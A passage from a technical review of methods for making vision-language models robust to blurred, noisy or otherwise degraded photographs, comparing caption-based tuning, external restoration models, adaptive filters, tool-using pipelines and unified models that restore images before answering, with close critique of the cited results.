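R is the information that the image and the text both contain, the two U terms are the information that only one of them contains, and S is the information that appears only when they are combined. For the question "What is the color of the traffic light?", nearly all the information is in U(image). Adding the caption "cars waiting at a red light" to the question moves that information into R.

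The full procedure estimates the four terms for every training example and captions only those in which U(image) is largest. The estimator works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as detecting hateful memes. It is also rough. On the hateful meme test set, captions raised the estimate of R by up to 88 percent, but random text raised it by 31 percent.

For general instruction tuning, they used Qwen2.5-VL-32B to caption a random 25 or 50 percent of about 984,000 examples. Despite the method's name, this model is much larger than the ones being trained. They used LoRA to train five models with 256 million to 8 billion parameters. None of the training images were degraded.

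They tested on GQA with three kinds of image noise at five severities. The column headings in their corruption tables, 0, 25 and 50 percent, give the share of training examples with captions. Each cell is the relative change from that model's clean score, so +5.1 means that accuracy rose by 5.1 percent of its clean value. It does not show how the model compares with the one in the next column. The table below converts the averages over all noise levels back into accuracy, in percent, on clean and then noisy images.

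| Model | No captions | 25% captioned | 50% captioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM 256M | 29.8 → 28.3 | 31.7 → 31.1 | 31.1 → 30.3 |
| SmolVLM 500M | 31.7 → 30.1 | 31.3 → 29.8 | 28.9 → 26.3 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 39.7 → 37.9 | 39.6 → 37.7 | 39.7 → 38.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 33.3 → 33.3 | 28.6 → 30.1 | 35.8 → 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 37.2 → 36.1 | 37.7 → 36.8 | 38.3 → 37.2 |

The most impressive result in the original table, +5.1 for the 4-billion-parameter model, comes from a model that does worse than its baseline on both clean and noisy images. Its clean score fell by 4.7 points, and noise raised it by only 1.5. Its accuracy rose steadily with noise severity, reaching 9.2 percent above its clean value at the strongest noise. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in other models, where severe corruption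 corrects some wrong answers but makes more right answers wrong, and attributes it to unstable predictions.

Whether the gain is positive or negative therefore depends largely on how tuning changed each model's clean score. It doesn't follow model size. At the 50 percent setting, captions helped the smallest model and the three largest but hurt the second smallest. Averaged over the five models, that setting raised scores by 0.6 points on noisy images and 0.4 on clean ones, while the 25 percent setting brought no gain on noisy images. Each setting had only one training run, so chance probably explains much of the variation between models.

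Ryan and colleagues suggest that a model trained with captions learns to rely on the text when the image is unclear. In the noise test, however, the only text is the question, so the model has little to rely on except which answers are common.

The method also has drawbacks that the averages don't show. On clean images, captioning 25 percent of the examples lowered TextVQA accuracy in four of the five models, from 38.4 to 21.9 percent in the smallest. This may be because a caption that already transcribes a sign gives the model less practice at reading signs. On HallusionBench, a test with misleading images and questions, captioning 50 percent of the examples reduced the errors classed as visual from 349 to 156 for SmolVLM 2.2B. But errors attributed to both image and text rose from 275 to 404, and total errors fell by only 8 percent.

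### Why clean performance survives, and what stays lost

Latent denoising is unlikely to harm a model's performance on clean images. At least 88 percent of the image tokens are intact at any point in training, a noised token keeps at least 85 percent of its original value, and the last stage gradually returns to ordinary tuning. The photograph also still supports the answer in nearly every example, whereas one blurred beyond recognition would not.

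The language model also leaves much encoded evidence unused, so there is room for improvement. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by increasing a model's attention to the relevant object. This corrected errors twice as often when their probe had found the evidence in the image tokens as when it had not. A loss that keeps such evidence distinct in the middle layers should help on both clean and degraded images, which is consistent with the general gains from latent denoising.

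The denoising loss can also help preserve information in the projector. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that 40 to 60 percent of an image's nearest neighbors change when its vectors pass through the projector, and that the patches with the greatest information loss predict wrong answers. In the LLaVA models, the denoising target is the vector from before the projector, so training discourages this information loss. In Qwen2.5-VL, the vectors from before the network that merges neighboring patches were nearly identical to one another, so the target comes from after that network and lacks any detail the merging discards.

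The frozen encoder still produces poor vectors for a blurred photograph, and the damage affects every token, whereas in training each altered token had mostly intact ones around it. The language model can still repair some of the damage. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked some of the information passing between patches and found that the language model could largely make up for it. But those patches still contained their own content. If a letter is blurred into a grey smudge, the language model can't work it out from the blank paper beside it.

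*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that general corrections to the image features recovered only about one point of a roughly ten-point drop across three models and 15 corruptions, because the damage differs from token to token. These corrections adjusted each token without using the rest of the image. Latent denoising lets the language model use the rest of the image, but it still reduced the average drop by only 0.2 to 1.4 points in the three models. Recovering more requires changing what the encoder produces or the image it receives.

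## Placing a restoration model in front of the multimodal model

A developer can also leave the multimodal model unchanged and put a restoration model, or restorer, in front of it. The restorer takes the degraded photograph and outputs an estimate of the clean one, and the multimodal model answers the question from that estimate. With the dark, noisy photograph of the road junction, the restorer brightens the scene and removes the grain, so the multimodal model receives a picture more like those in its training data.

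Placing a restoration model in front of the multimodal model leaves the multimodal model's weights unchanged, so the method also works with commercial models available only through an API. One restorer can serve several models, and its training needs pairs of clean and degraded images but no questions or answers. If clean images bypass the restorer, accuracy on them does not fall. The restorer can only put the surviving evidence into a form that the encoder handles well and fill the gaps with likely guesses, because the data-processing inequality implies that processing a degraded image cannot add information about the original.

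### Why a faithful picture can still give a wrong answer

Developers usually train restorers to reproduce the clean pixels and compare the restorers by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). PSNR is −10 · log₁₀ of the mean squared error (MSE) between the restored and the clean image. Higher is better, and cutting the MSE to a tenth adds 10 dB.

PSNR gives every pixel the same weight, but the answer to a question may depend on very few of them. Suppose the red lamp of a traffic light fills one of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches. One restorer leaves an error of 0.05 on every value in the picture, which gives an MSE of 0.0025 and a PSNR of 26.0 dB. Another reproduces everything else perfectly but turns the lamp green, changing its color from (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). Its MSE is 0.43/576, or 0.0007, and its PSNR is 31.3 dB, so the picture with the wrong light scores about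 5 dB higher.

As in distillation, training on squared error favors averages. If the degraded lamp is equally likely to be red or green, the estimate with the smallest expected error is (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), a dark yellow that matches neither. Across a whole picture, this averaging smooths away edges and texture. Hao and colleagues say this is why training on pixel error limits the sharpness of restored images.

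In Tang and colleagues' *Robust-U1*, training Bagel to restore images raised PSNR substantially, from 14.4 to 20.9 dB, but raised its R-Bench score only from 0.577 to 0.597.

### Earlier results with image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers met the same problem years earlier. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?*, put eight haze-removal methods in front of three classifiers. They added haze to about 30,000 photographs of objects, using the distance-based formula given earlier, and also collected 4,610 real hazy pictures.

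The classifier AlexNet, trained on clear images, scored 71.7 percent on clear images and 21.7 percent in the heaviest haze. Haze removal raised the latter score to at most 42.5 percent. Training AlexNet on hazy images, without haze removal, gave 51.9 percent. Removing haze from both the training and test images was no better than leaving both hazy.

Pei and colleagues conclude that haze removal brings little benefit because it introduces no new information. That holds for a developer who can retrain the classifier, but for a model that can't be retrained, haze removal raised accuracy from 21.7 to 42.5 percent, recovering about 40 percent of the accuracy lost to haze. *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (2018) similarly found that restoration sometimes helped classifiers trained on clear images, mainly with haze and motion blur, but accuracy never came close to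 its level on clear images.

Pei and colleagues also ranked the eight methods by PSNR and by the classifier's accuracy after haze removal. Across five strengths of haze, the correlation between the two rankings was between −0.31 and 0.36. With only eight methods, correlations this small can't be distinguished from zero. When they sorted the restored pictures by eye into better and worse groups, the classifier was about equally accurate on both.

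One remedy is to train the restorer on the recognizer's own loss. The recognizer stays frozen, and training adjusts the restorer R to reduce

−log P(answer | R(d(x)), question).

A restorer can be trained on a recognizer's errors, which pass back through the recognizer so that the restorer learns to preserve what the recognizer needs. Pei and colleagues cite a 2016 system that combined denoising and classification in one model and improved both. Training a restorer this way with a multimodal model requires access to the model's weights and a backward pass through billions of parameters at every training step, and the restorer may suit only that model. The problem of invalid labels also returns. If the degraded picture no longer shows the color of the lamp, the restorer can lower the loss by painting lamps red whenever "red" is the most common answer. Adding a pixel loss limits this but doesn't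 prevent it. In the experiments described below, the external restorers did not learn from a multimodal model's answers.

### Five restorers in front of three multimodal models

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They applied five degradations (Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog) to the images of several benchmarks and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B with and without restoration.

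Two of the five restorers, NAFNet for noise and blur and MWFormer for snow and fog, compute the clean image directly. The other three are diffusion models, which start from noise and generate an image in many small steps, guided by the degraded picture. They are DiffBIR for noise, SUPIR for blur and DA-CLIP for snow and fog. Xing and colleagues chose the restorer to suit each degradation, so no detector had to identify the damage.

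The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy in percent on TextVQA, which tests text reading. Its score on clean images is 77.9.

| Degradation | Not restored | Direct restorer | Diffusion restorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.5 | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| Motion blur | 61.4 | 70.3 | 38.3 |
| Defocus blur | 54.2 | 53.9 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 64.6 | 65.4 | 49.0 |
| Fog | 73.7 | 73.6 | 51.8 |

The direct restorers recovered more than half of the loss from motion blur and about 30 percent of the loss from noise, but did almost nothing for the other three degradations. Averaged over all five, they recovered 2.6 of the 14 points lost. The diffusion restorers lowered the score every time, by 20 points on average. They also lowered both LLaVA models' TextVQA scores in nearly every case.

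Motion blur is the only degradation for which direct restoration clearly helped all three models, by 2.4 points for LLaVA-1.5, 4.2 for LLaVA-1.6 and 8.9 for Qwen. This is probably because NAFNet learned deblurring from GoPro, a collection of pictures with motion blur, and was not trained on out-of-focus pictures. Like a multimodal model, a restoration model can fail on types of degradation that were not in its training data.

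Other parts of the study are less reliable. Qwen scores exactly 0.00 on the ScienceQA questions with images for every combination of restorer and degradation, compared with 79.3 on clean images and at least 75.4 on degraded ones. Guessing alone would get some multiple-choice questions right, so the zeros suggest a fault in the evaluation, such as missing images or unreadable answers. LLaVA-1.5's scores on MMMU, the exam questions with images, are also suspicious. They are exactly 31.0 for all five degradations after direct restoration and exactly 33.1 for all five after diffusion restoration, both above the clean score of 28.7. Five differently damaged sets of images should not give identical results. The TextVQA scores are more trustworthy because they vary plausibly with the damage.

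The paradox in the title is that some scores rose when the images got worse. LLaVA-1.5 gained 1.1 points on average on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with pictures. Xing and colleagues suggest that degradation makes the model focus on the relevant regions, and they found that its attention was more concentrated when ScienceQA images were degraded. But LLaVA-1.5 scored only 23.3 on the clean MathVista images, so many of its answers there may depend little on the picture. Qwen scored 61.6 on the clean images and did not improve under any degradation. It lost 4 to 9 points under four of them and nothing under fog.

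### A small filter tuned during use

Xing and colleagues conclude that the best picture for a model is not always the one people prefer, and they propose a filter that adjusts itself to each input. Their method, VQ-TTT, changes the image v to

v′ = (1 + b)v − b · (v ∗ K),

where v ∗ K is a blurred copy of the image and b is a learned number. The width of the blur is learned too. If a pixel of the lamp has the value 0.5 and its blurred value is 0.4, b = 1 gives 0.6, which sharpens the lamp against its surroundings, and b = −0.5 gives 0.45, which softens it. The method also trains small LoRA corrections, about 100,000 weights in total, in the first two layers of the image encoder.

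No correct answer is available during use, so the method instead reduces the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

summed over the possible outputs y. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. At 0.9 and 0.1 it falls to 0.33. The loss falls just as much if the model becomes sure of the wrong color, so the method can reinforce a plausible guess. It also needs gradients from inside the model, which rules out commercial models behind an interface.

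The gains are small. For LLaVA-1.5 they are 2.7 points on MMMU, 1.1 on MathVista, 0.5 on TextVQA and 0.3 on ScienceQA. For LLaVA-1.6 they are 1.0 point on MathVista and at most 0.3 on the other three. The baselines match the clean scores from the first experiment, so the images in this test were apparently undegraded. Xing and colleagues say the method raises robustness scores by up to 8.6 percent, but the only 8.6 in their results table is a drop on the reasoning part of MME.

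The size of that loss depends on which baseline is right, because the two tables list different reasoning scores, 357.9 and 316.4, for the same LLaVA-1.5 on the same clean images. The score with the filter is 307.9. These results don't show that the filter helps with poor photographs. There is also reason to doubt that it could do much for noise, because sharpening amplifies noise and blurring removes fine detail along with the noise.

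### External restorers on R-Bench

Two later papers compare external restorers with unified models that restore images themselves. Hao and colleagues put a restorer in front of Bagel and tested it on the degraded half of R-Bench. The score rose from 61.64 to 65.05, while their own trained model reached 67.07. For the restorer, they cite the paper that introduced NAFNet. This is the best evidence that an external restorer can help with a realistic mixture of damage, since the scores with and without it come from the same model and test. However, it is a single result from one model, and it doesn't show how the restorer affects clean images.

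Tang and colleagues, in *Robust-U1*, placed four restorers in front of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows R-Bench scores averaged over the three degradation strengths.

| Restorer | Multiple choice | Open questions | Captions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose | 0.640 | 0.373 | 0.659 | 0.551 |
| Denoising | 0.637 | 0.380 | 0.619 | 0.546 |
| Dehazing | 0.634 | 0.387 | 0.590 | 0.537 |
| Deblurring | 0.591 | 0.351 | 0.499 | 0.458 |

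The comparison doesn't include Qwen2.5-VL-7B without a restorer, so it can't show whether any of the four restorers helped. The closest candidate for that baseline is a "standard MLLM" without restoration, which scores 0.620 in a table of running times. Tang and colleagues don't name this model, but they describe the hardware as suited to a model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's class. If it is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, every restorer lowered the score, by between 0.07 and 0.16.

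The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL can't substitute for the missing row. The larger model with a restorer scores far higher on captions than the smaller model without one, but lower on open questions, which looks more like a difference in answer style or test setup than an effect of restoration. The overall figure for deblurring also seems wrong, since its nine separate scores average 0.48.

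Tang and colleagues argue that restorers aimed at visual quality do not supply what a multimodal model needs. Their table is weak evidence for this, partly because three of the four restorers were each built for one type of degradation but were applied to all 33 types in R-Bench. A deblurring network is a poor choice for an image with compression damage, whatever its training objective.

### How late clean information still helps

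In token-swapping experiments from November 2026, Bhutani and colleagues measured how far into a model better image information still helps. They define the repair limit as the layer where swapping in clean image tokens recovers half as many answers as it does at the model's input. The table gives this limit on MMBench's multiple-choice questions for all seven models they tested.

| Model | Repair limit | Layers | Share of depth |
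|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10.0 | 32 | 31% |
| Idefics3-8B | 10.6 | 32 | 33% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 15.6 | 40 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.0 | 32 | 40% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17.4 | 36 | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.1 | 28 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26.4 | 48 | 55% |

The limit hardly depends on the kind of damage. Within a model, it differed by at most 1.4 layers between blur, noise and darkness, each at a strength chosen to lower accuracy by about 15 points. Gemma's limit varies with the task, from layer 26 on MMBench to layer 22 on GQA.

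Restored images also correct fewer errors at later layers. For LLaVA, the share of repairable noise errors that Restormer's output corrected fell from 56.5 percent at the front of the model to 39.1 percent at layer 8 and zero at layer 12. For Qwen2-VL, it fell from 70.1 percent at the front to 68.7 percent at layer 10 and 9.0 percent at layer 18.

A restorer in front of the model always acts before the model processes the image. Timing matters for systems that start on the degraded image and call the restorer only when the model seems uncertain. Once the model has run a third to a half of its layers, swapping in better image tokens achieves little, so the system has to run the restored image through the model from the beginning.

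The study also suggests that a restorer's accuracy matters most in a small part of the picture. About 15 encoder tokens, or 2.6 percent of the grid, account for half of the repair in LLaVA, and a restorer can get that part of the picture wrong with little effect on its PSNR. The tokens match parts of the picture only loosely, because each token also draws on other patches, and the influential ones need not lie on the object in question.

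Restormer's success rates count the errors that restoration repaired but not the correct answers it may have broken, so they are not net gains in accuracy. The test conditions also favored Restormer, since it was a denoiser for Gaussian noise and the images were damaged with Gaussian noise.

### One restorer or several specialists

An all-purpose restoration model can estimate the clean version of any image without anyone first identifying the type of damage. It can also do this for mixtures of damage, as long as they resemble its training data. Models specialized for one type of damage can do better on that type, but the system then needs a way to choose which one to use for each image.

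Cai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Degradation-Aware Image Enhancement via Vision-Language Classification*, use Qwen2.5-VL as the detector. It assigns each picture to one of four classes, without any extra training:

- For noise, blur or compression, a diffusion model restores the picture, and a different restorer handles any regions that contain text.
- For reflections, detectors mark the strong ones, an inpainting model fills in the marked areas, and NAFNet reduces the rest.
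- For motion blur, NAFNet sharpens the picture, and a face-restoration model then works on any faces.
- Pictures with no visible damage skip restoration.

The system treats text separately because diffusion restorers often distort characters, which is consistent with the TextVQA results above. OPPO runs these restoration modules on its phones, where they process tens of thousands of pictures a day. But Cai and colleagues show only example pictures and report neither detection accuracy nor question-answering scores, so their paper offers a design others can copy but no evidence that it makes a model more accurate.

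The detector can assign only one class per picture, which is a problem for the junction photograph because it is blurred, compressed, dark and noisy. None of the classes covers darkness. Detection is also uneven. In the *SpaceDG* experiments, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite failed to recognize most haze.

### When to skip restoration

Restoring every image can cost more than it gains. Let p again be the share of degraded images, g the gain on them and c the loss on clean ones. If a detector sends a share h of the degraded images and a share f of the clean ones to the restorer, the average score changes by

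p·h·g − (1 − p)·f·c.

With invented values of p = 0.2, g = 4 and c = 2, restoring every image (h = f = 1) loses 0.8 points. Using a detector with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1 gains 0.56 points instead. All the comparisons above start from degraded images, so developers have to measure c, the loss from restoring a clean image, themselves.

A picture can also be damaged without the damage affecting the question. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocIntent*, tested this on WildDoc, a benchmark of photographed documents, charts and tables with real blur, shadows, creases and screen patterns. Their system needs no training:

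1. The multimodal model receives the picture and the question and judges whether it can answer. If so, it answers.
2. If not, it names the damage that most hinders the answer and calls a matching tool, such as deblurring, shadow removal, flattening of a curved page or rotation.
3. It compares the pictures from before and after, looking only at the evidence for this question. If the text has become harder to read, the system restores the earlier picture and disables that tool.
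4. The process starts again with the current picture, for at most ten rounds.

The table shows the average score on the benchmark's three parts. Where the two models used different numbers of tools, Qwen's comes first.

| Strategy | Tools per question | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 0 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| All five quality tools, fixed order | 5 | 63.5 | 79.5 |
| A tool for all damage the model detects | 2.78 / 2.47 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
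| Experts who don't know the question | 2.35 | 71.8 | 84.0 |
| Experts who know the question | 1.55 | 72.2 | 84.5 |
| DocIntent | 1.69 / 1.16 | 71.6 | 84.3 |

Running every tool lowered Qwen's score by 5.0 points and Gemini's by 3.5. Running only the tools that matched the detected damage avoided this loss but did not raise scores, so identifying the damage was not enough. The experts' results suggest that better tool choice and knowledge of the question both help. With Qwen, experts gained about 3 points by choosing tools better than the model did, and a little more when they knew the question and could leave harmless damage alone.

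The undo step accounts for much of the system's gain with Qwen, the weaker model. Without it, Qwen scored 69.2 and Gemini 83.7. With a more detailed prompt and no tools, both models scored slightly below their starting points, so the prompt does not explain the gain. DocIntent also improved other commercial models, by as much as 8.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the prompt-only control was run only on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemini. Answers also became more stable across WildDoc's photographs of each document under four conditions, and the share of questions that Qwen got right under all four rose from 49.7 to 55.6 percent.

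These results come from documents, where a restorer that slightly distorts a character can change the answer. Restoring every image may do less harm in street scenes. Still, the undo step is a useful safeguard for any type of picture and adds little overhead, if the model can identify which of two versions is easier to read.

### Delay and invented detail

A direct restorer adds one pass through a network, while a diffusion restorer adds one per step, and many take dozens of steps. Tang and colleagues timed their unified model, which restores in 50 steps. It took 1.8 seconds per question without restoration, 24.6 seconds when it restored only if a detector found damage, and 55 seconds when it restored every image. The 50 steps alone take about 41 seconds at the reported speed. An external diffusion model of similar size would be about as slow, although newer ones, such as the one Cai and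 colleagues use for noise, blur and compression, need only one to five steps. DocIntent also adds model calls, because every tool it tries requires a judgment before and a comparison after.

The more serious risk is that the restored picture contains things that were never in the scene. Tang and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- invented structure, such as a blurry circle that becomes a face
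- wrong attributes, such as a red car that comes out blue
- false sharpness, such as an unreadable license plate that becomes a crisp but made-up number

Diffusion restorers are especially prone to this, because they generate one likely picture instead of an average of the possible ones. The dark yellow lamp in the earlier example is wrong but looks uncertain. A diffusion restorer would produce a bright red or green lamp, and the multimodal model would have no sign that the color was a guess.

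Guiding a restoration model with text can add errors to the picture when the text is wrong. *Unified Diffusion Transformer for High-fidelity Text-Aware Image Restoration* (2025) uses a multimodal model and a text-recognition module to guess the words in a degraded picture, then guides the restorer with their guess. The restored pictures are scored by running a text reader on them and computing F1, which penalizes both missed and false words. The score was 48.0 without guidance, 53.8 with the guessed words and 59.7 with the true words. At the most severe level of damage, using only the multimodal model or only the text-recognition module gave wrong words, and the restorer drew them into the picture. If the same multimodal model then answers a question about the text, it reads its own earlier guess from the restored picture.

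A developer can guard against details invented by the restoration model by asking the multimodal model the same question about both the degraded picture and the restored one. If it answers "I can't tell" for the degraded picture and "red" for the restored one, the restoration model may have added the color. The system can then report the answer as uncertain. This check requires a second run of the multimodal model.

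## Training one model to restore the image and then answer

A unified model can also generate images, so it can restore a degraded photograph itself, and its developers can train restoration and answering together. Hao and colleagues published CLEAR in April 2026, and Tang and colleagues published Robust-U1, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, in June. Both methods train the two tasks together, starting from the open model Bagel.

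### Two encodings of the same picture

*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes Bagel, a model with two image encoders. For answering questions, Bagel uses SigLIP2, which learned from captions and can drop detail that captions leave out. For generating images, it uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress a picture into a grid of numbers, called a latent, and rebuild the picture from it. A 512 × 512 color image has 786,432 values, and its latent has 65,536 (64 × 64 × 16). Because the rebuilt picture must match the original, the latent must keep edges, textures and colors. Two networks, each with 7 billion parameters, process the two encodings and share attention at every layer, so each can use the other's content.

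Bagel generates a latent by rectified flow. Let x₀ be a clean latent and ε random noise. Training mixes them,

x(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + tε,

and teaches the network to predict the difference v = ε − x₀ from the mixture. To generate, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and subtracts small portions of v until it reaches t = 0. If one number in the latent is 0.8 and its noise is −0.4, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and v is −1.2. Subtracting half of v gives back 0.8. For restoration, the network also receives the degraded picture, which steers it toward the scene in that picture.

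There is some evidence that the generation side holds details that the answering side lacks. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) used 2,084 pairs of images that differ in one small respect, such as an object's color, to measure how strongly each side's encoding responded to the edit compared with a meaningless change of the same size in the same region. The generation-side encoding responded more strongly in all 24 combinations of six models and four kinds of edit. However, they did not test degraded images, and an encoding that registers fine changes may also register noise.

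### Why unified models do not do this untrained

Generating an image before answering usually makes unified models less accurate. In *UniG2U-Bench*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models answer 3,000 questions both directly and after generating an intermediate image. Generating the image first lowered Show-o2's accuracy from 31.6 to 26.6 percent and Ovis-U1's from 32.2 to 24.2. Bagel's rose slightly, from 35.8 to 36.1, mainly because of puzzles such as mazes, where drawing the intermediate states helps. On perception questions, which are closer to reading a poor photograph, Bagel's accuracy fell from 40.0 to 37.3. Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to errors in the generated image that carry over into the answer.

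Hao and colleagues say one reason unified models do not use generation to cope with degraded images is that their training treats generating and answering as separate tasks. The models are therefore never trained to generate an image in order to answer a question. Bagel was also trained on few poor-quality images, because Deng and colleagues removed blurry and low-quality ones from its web documents.

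The other reason is that the VAE must turn the latent into pixels, and SigLIP2 must encode those pixels again, before the model can reason about a generated picture. Hao and colleagues say that these two frozen networks keep the training signal from passing from the answer back to the generator. Freezing a network only keeps its weights from changing, and the signal can still pass back through it, as it does when a restorer learns from a frozen recognizer. But training through both networks does take a lot of computation.

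### CLEAR: restoring when the picture is too poor

A model trained with CLEAR works in up to five steps:

1. It writes a short analysis of the picture's quality and of what the question requires.
2. If the picture is good enough, it answers. Otherwise it outputs a marker that starts restoration.
3. It generates a restored latent in 30 steps.
4. The latent goes straight into the model's reasoning, next to the tokens of the degraded picture, without becoming pixels first.
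5. The model writes a second analysis and answers.

For the junction photograph, the first analysis might note that the traffic light is too dark and noisy to read, and the second might describe a glowing top lamp.

The supervised stage teaches this pattern with 24,886 examples. As described earlier, an example shows a direct answer if untrained Bagel could answer from the degraded picture, and restoration before the answer if it could not. The loss has three parts:

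L = L(text) + 0.5 · L(latent) + 0.1 · L(match).

L(latent) pulls the generated latent toward the clean image's latent. L(match) pulls the model's internal representation of the generated latent toward its representation of the clean image's SigLIP vectors, the only kind of visual input Bagel had learned to use to answer questions. Training updates only the language-model part and keeps the encoders and the VAE frozen.

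Reinforcement learning follows, on 24,480 other examples and without the two image losses. For the text, Hao and colleagues use GRPO, as Robust-R1 does. For the picture, they use an extension called Flow-GRPO, which adds a little randomness to each generation step so that every step has a probability. If the model predicts μ as the next latent and actually reaches x, the log-probability is

−‖x − μ‖² / (2s²) + constant,

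where s is the size of the randomness. If the attempt ends in an above-average reward, training moves μ toward x, and otherwise away from it. Training on all 30 steps of four attempts per question would take too much memory, so CLEAR picks one step at random from each attempt.

### A reward that favors restoring

The reward gives a weight of 0.75 to the correctness of the answer, which GPT-4.1-mini grades, 0.10 to the output format and 0.15 to the decision whether to restore. With the correct format, these are the totals:

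| Outcome | Correctness | Decision | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored, right answer | 0.75 | +0.15 | 1.00 |
| Direct, right answer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Restored, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Direct, wrong answer | 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

Hao and colleagues describe a correct direct answer as neutral, but GRPO compares attempts with one another, and restoring earns 0.15 more than not restoring whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability a after restoring and b without it. Restoring then has the higher expected reward when

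0.1 + 0.9a > 0.9b − 0.05, or a > b − 0.17.

The reward therefore favors restoration unless restoration lowers the chance of a right answer by more than 17 percentage points. It includes no penalty for the time taken.

Even so, the trained model restores selectively, processing 5.2 percent of images at low severity, 12.2 percent at middle severity and 36.4 percent at high severity. This probably comes from the supervised examples. GRPO also has no restored attempt for comparison when all four attempts at a question skip restoration. Longer training or larger groups might increase how often the model restores, so a developer who wants to limit delay should add a small penalty for restoring.

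### What CLEAR gains

The scores below are averages over the six benchmarks of MMD-Bench, whose degradation types CLEAR also trained on.

| Version | Clean | Highest severity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 66.86 | 59.57 | 7.29 |
| Supervised stage only | 69.34 | 63.04 | 6.30 |
| With reinforcement learning on text only | 69.85 | 63.52 | 6.33 |
| With reinforcement learning, picture passed on as pixels | 70.14 | 63.72 | 6.42 |
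| Full CLEAR | 70.27 | 64.96 | 5.31 |

The paper's text gives the final drop as 5.56 points, but its table gives 5.31, which is what subtracting the two scores yields.

The supervised stage accounts for about two-thirds of the gain at the highest severity. Reinforcement learning on the text alone, or with the image passed on as pixels, raises scores on clean and degraded images about equally, so the drop between them stays near 6.4 points. Only the full method, which trains the generator on the answers and feeds the latent directly into the reasoning, reduces the drop by another point. This fits the argument for the direct connection, although each result comes from a single training run.

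Hao and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the restored latent by replacing it with the latent of the degraded image and keeping everything else the same. The score at the highest severity fell from 64.96 to 62.06. The model restores only about 36 percent of those images, so the loss on the affected questions is roughly 8 points. The test may overstate the benefit of restoration, because the model learned in training to treat whatever appears in that position as a cleaned-up image, and a degraded one could mislead it.

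Like an external restorer, a model that restores the image itself can only put the surviving evidence into a more usable form and add likely detail. It therefore can't recover structure absent from the degraded input, although some researchers conclude that it does.

A useful control would train a model to use the degraded picture's own latent without restoring the picture. Ru and colleagues show why this might work. They compressed the generation-side encoding into 256 tokens and let Bagel's text tokens draw on them, without generating a picture. This model averaged 59.6 percent accuracy over five benchmarks of ordinary images, compared with 53.6 percent for a copy of Bagel tuned on the same data without these tokens. If a similar method worked on degraded images, it would avoid the delay and invented detail that come with restoration.

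The gain also depends on the type of degradation, ranging from 3.6 points for graffiti to 7.2 for motion blur. Blur spreads evidence over neighboring pixels, whereas graffiti covers it completely.

### Robust-U1: restoring every image

Robust-U1 always restores the picture and then answers from both versions. Tang and colleagues train Bagel in three stages:

1. Bagel learns to restore images from 750,000 pairs of clean and corrupted ImageNet-C pictures, using the rectified-flow loss. Only the generating network changes.
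2. Flow-GRPO improves the restored pictures with two rewards, on images from the same team's Robust-R1 data. Again only the generating network changes.
3. Both networks learn to answer questions with written reasoning. The input contains the degraded picture, the restored picture and the question, in that order.

The pixel-level reward is the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares small patches of the restored picture r and the original o by brightness, contrast and structure, and averages the product l · c · s over all patches. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero,

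l = 2μᵣμₒ / (μᵣ² + μₒ²), c = 2σᵣσₒ / (σᵣ² + σₒ²), s = σᵣₒ / (σᵣσₒ),

where μ is a patch's mean, σ its standard deviation and σᵣₒ the covariance of the two patches. Suppose the patch around a traffic light has a mean of 0.4 instead of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9 with the original. Then l = 0.98, c = 0.80 and s = 0.90, and the patch scores 0.70.

The semantic reward compares the summary vectors that a small frozen CLIP model produces for the two pictures:

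R(semantic) = exp(−5 · (1 − similarity)).

A similarity of 0.98 gives a reward of 0.90, and a similarity of 0.90 gives 0.61. Neither reward depends on a question or its answer, so both, like PSNR, can stay high when the one detail needed to answer the question is wrong.

Giving the model both pictures in stage 3 lets it check the restored one against the original. The paper does not compare this with a model that receives only the restored picture, so the benefit of keeping both is unknown.

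### Where the R-Bench gain comes from

Robust-U1's overall score on R-Bench rose from 0.577 to 0.740. Most of the gain came from captions, where the judge tends to give fuller answers higher scores. The table averages each task's scores over the three degradation strengths.

| Version | Multiple choice | Open questions | Captions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 0.652 | 0.626 | 0.454 | 0.577 |
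| Stages 1 and 2 | 0.693 | 0.662 | 0.632 | 0.662 |
| All stages, without the SSIM reward | 0.695 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
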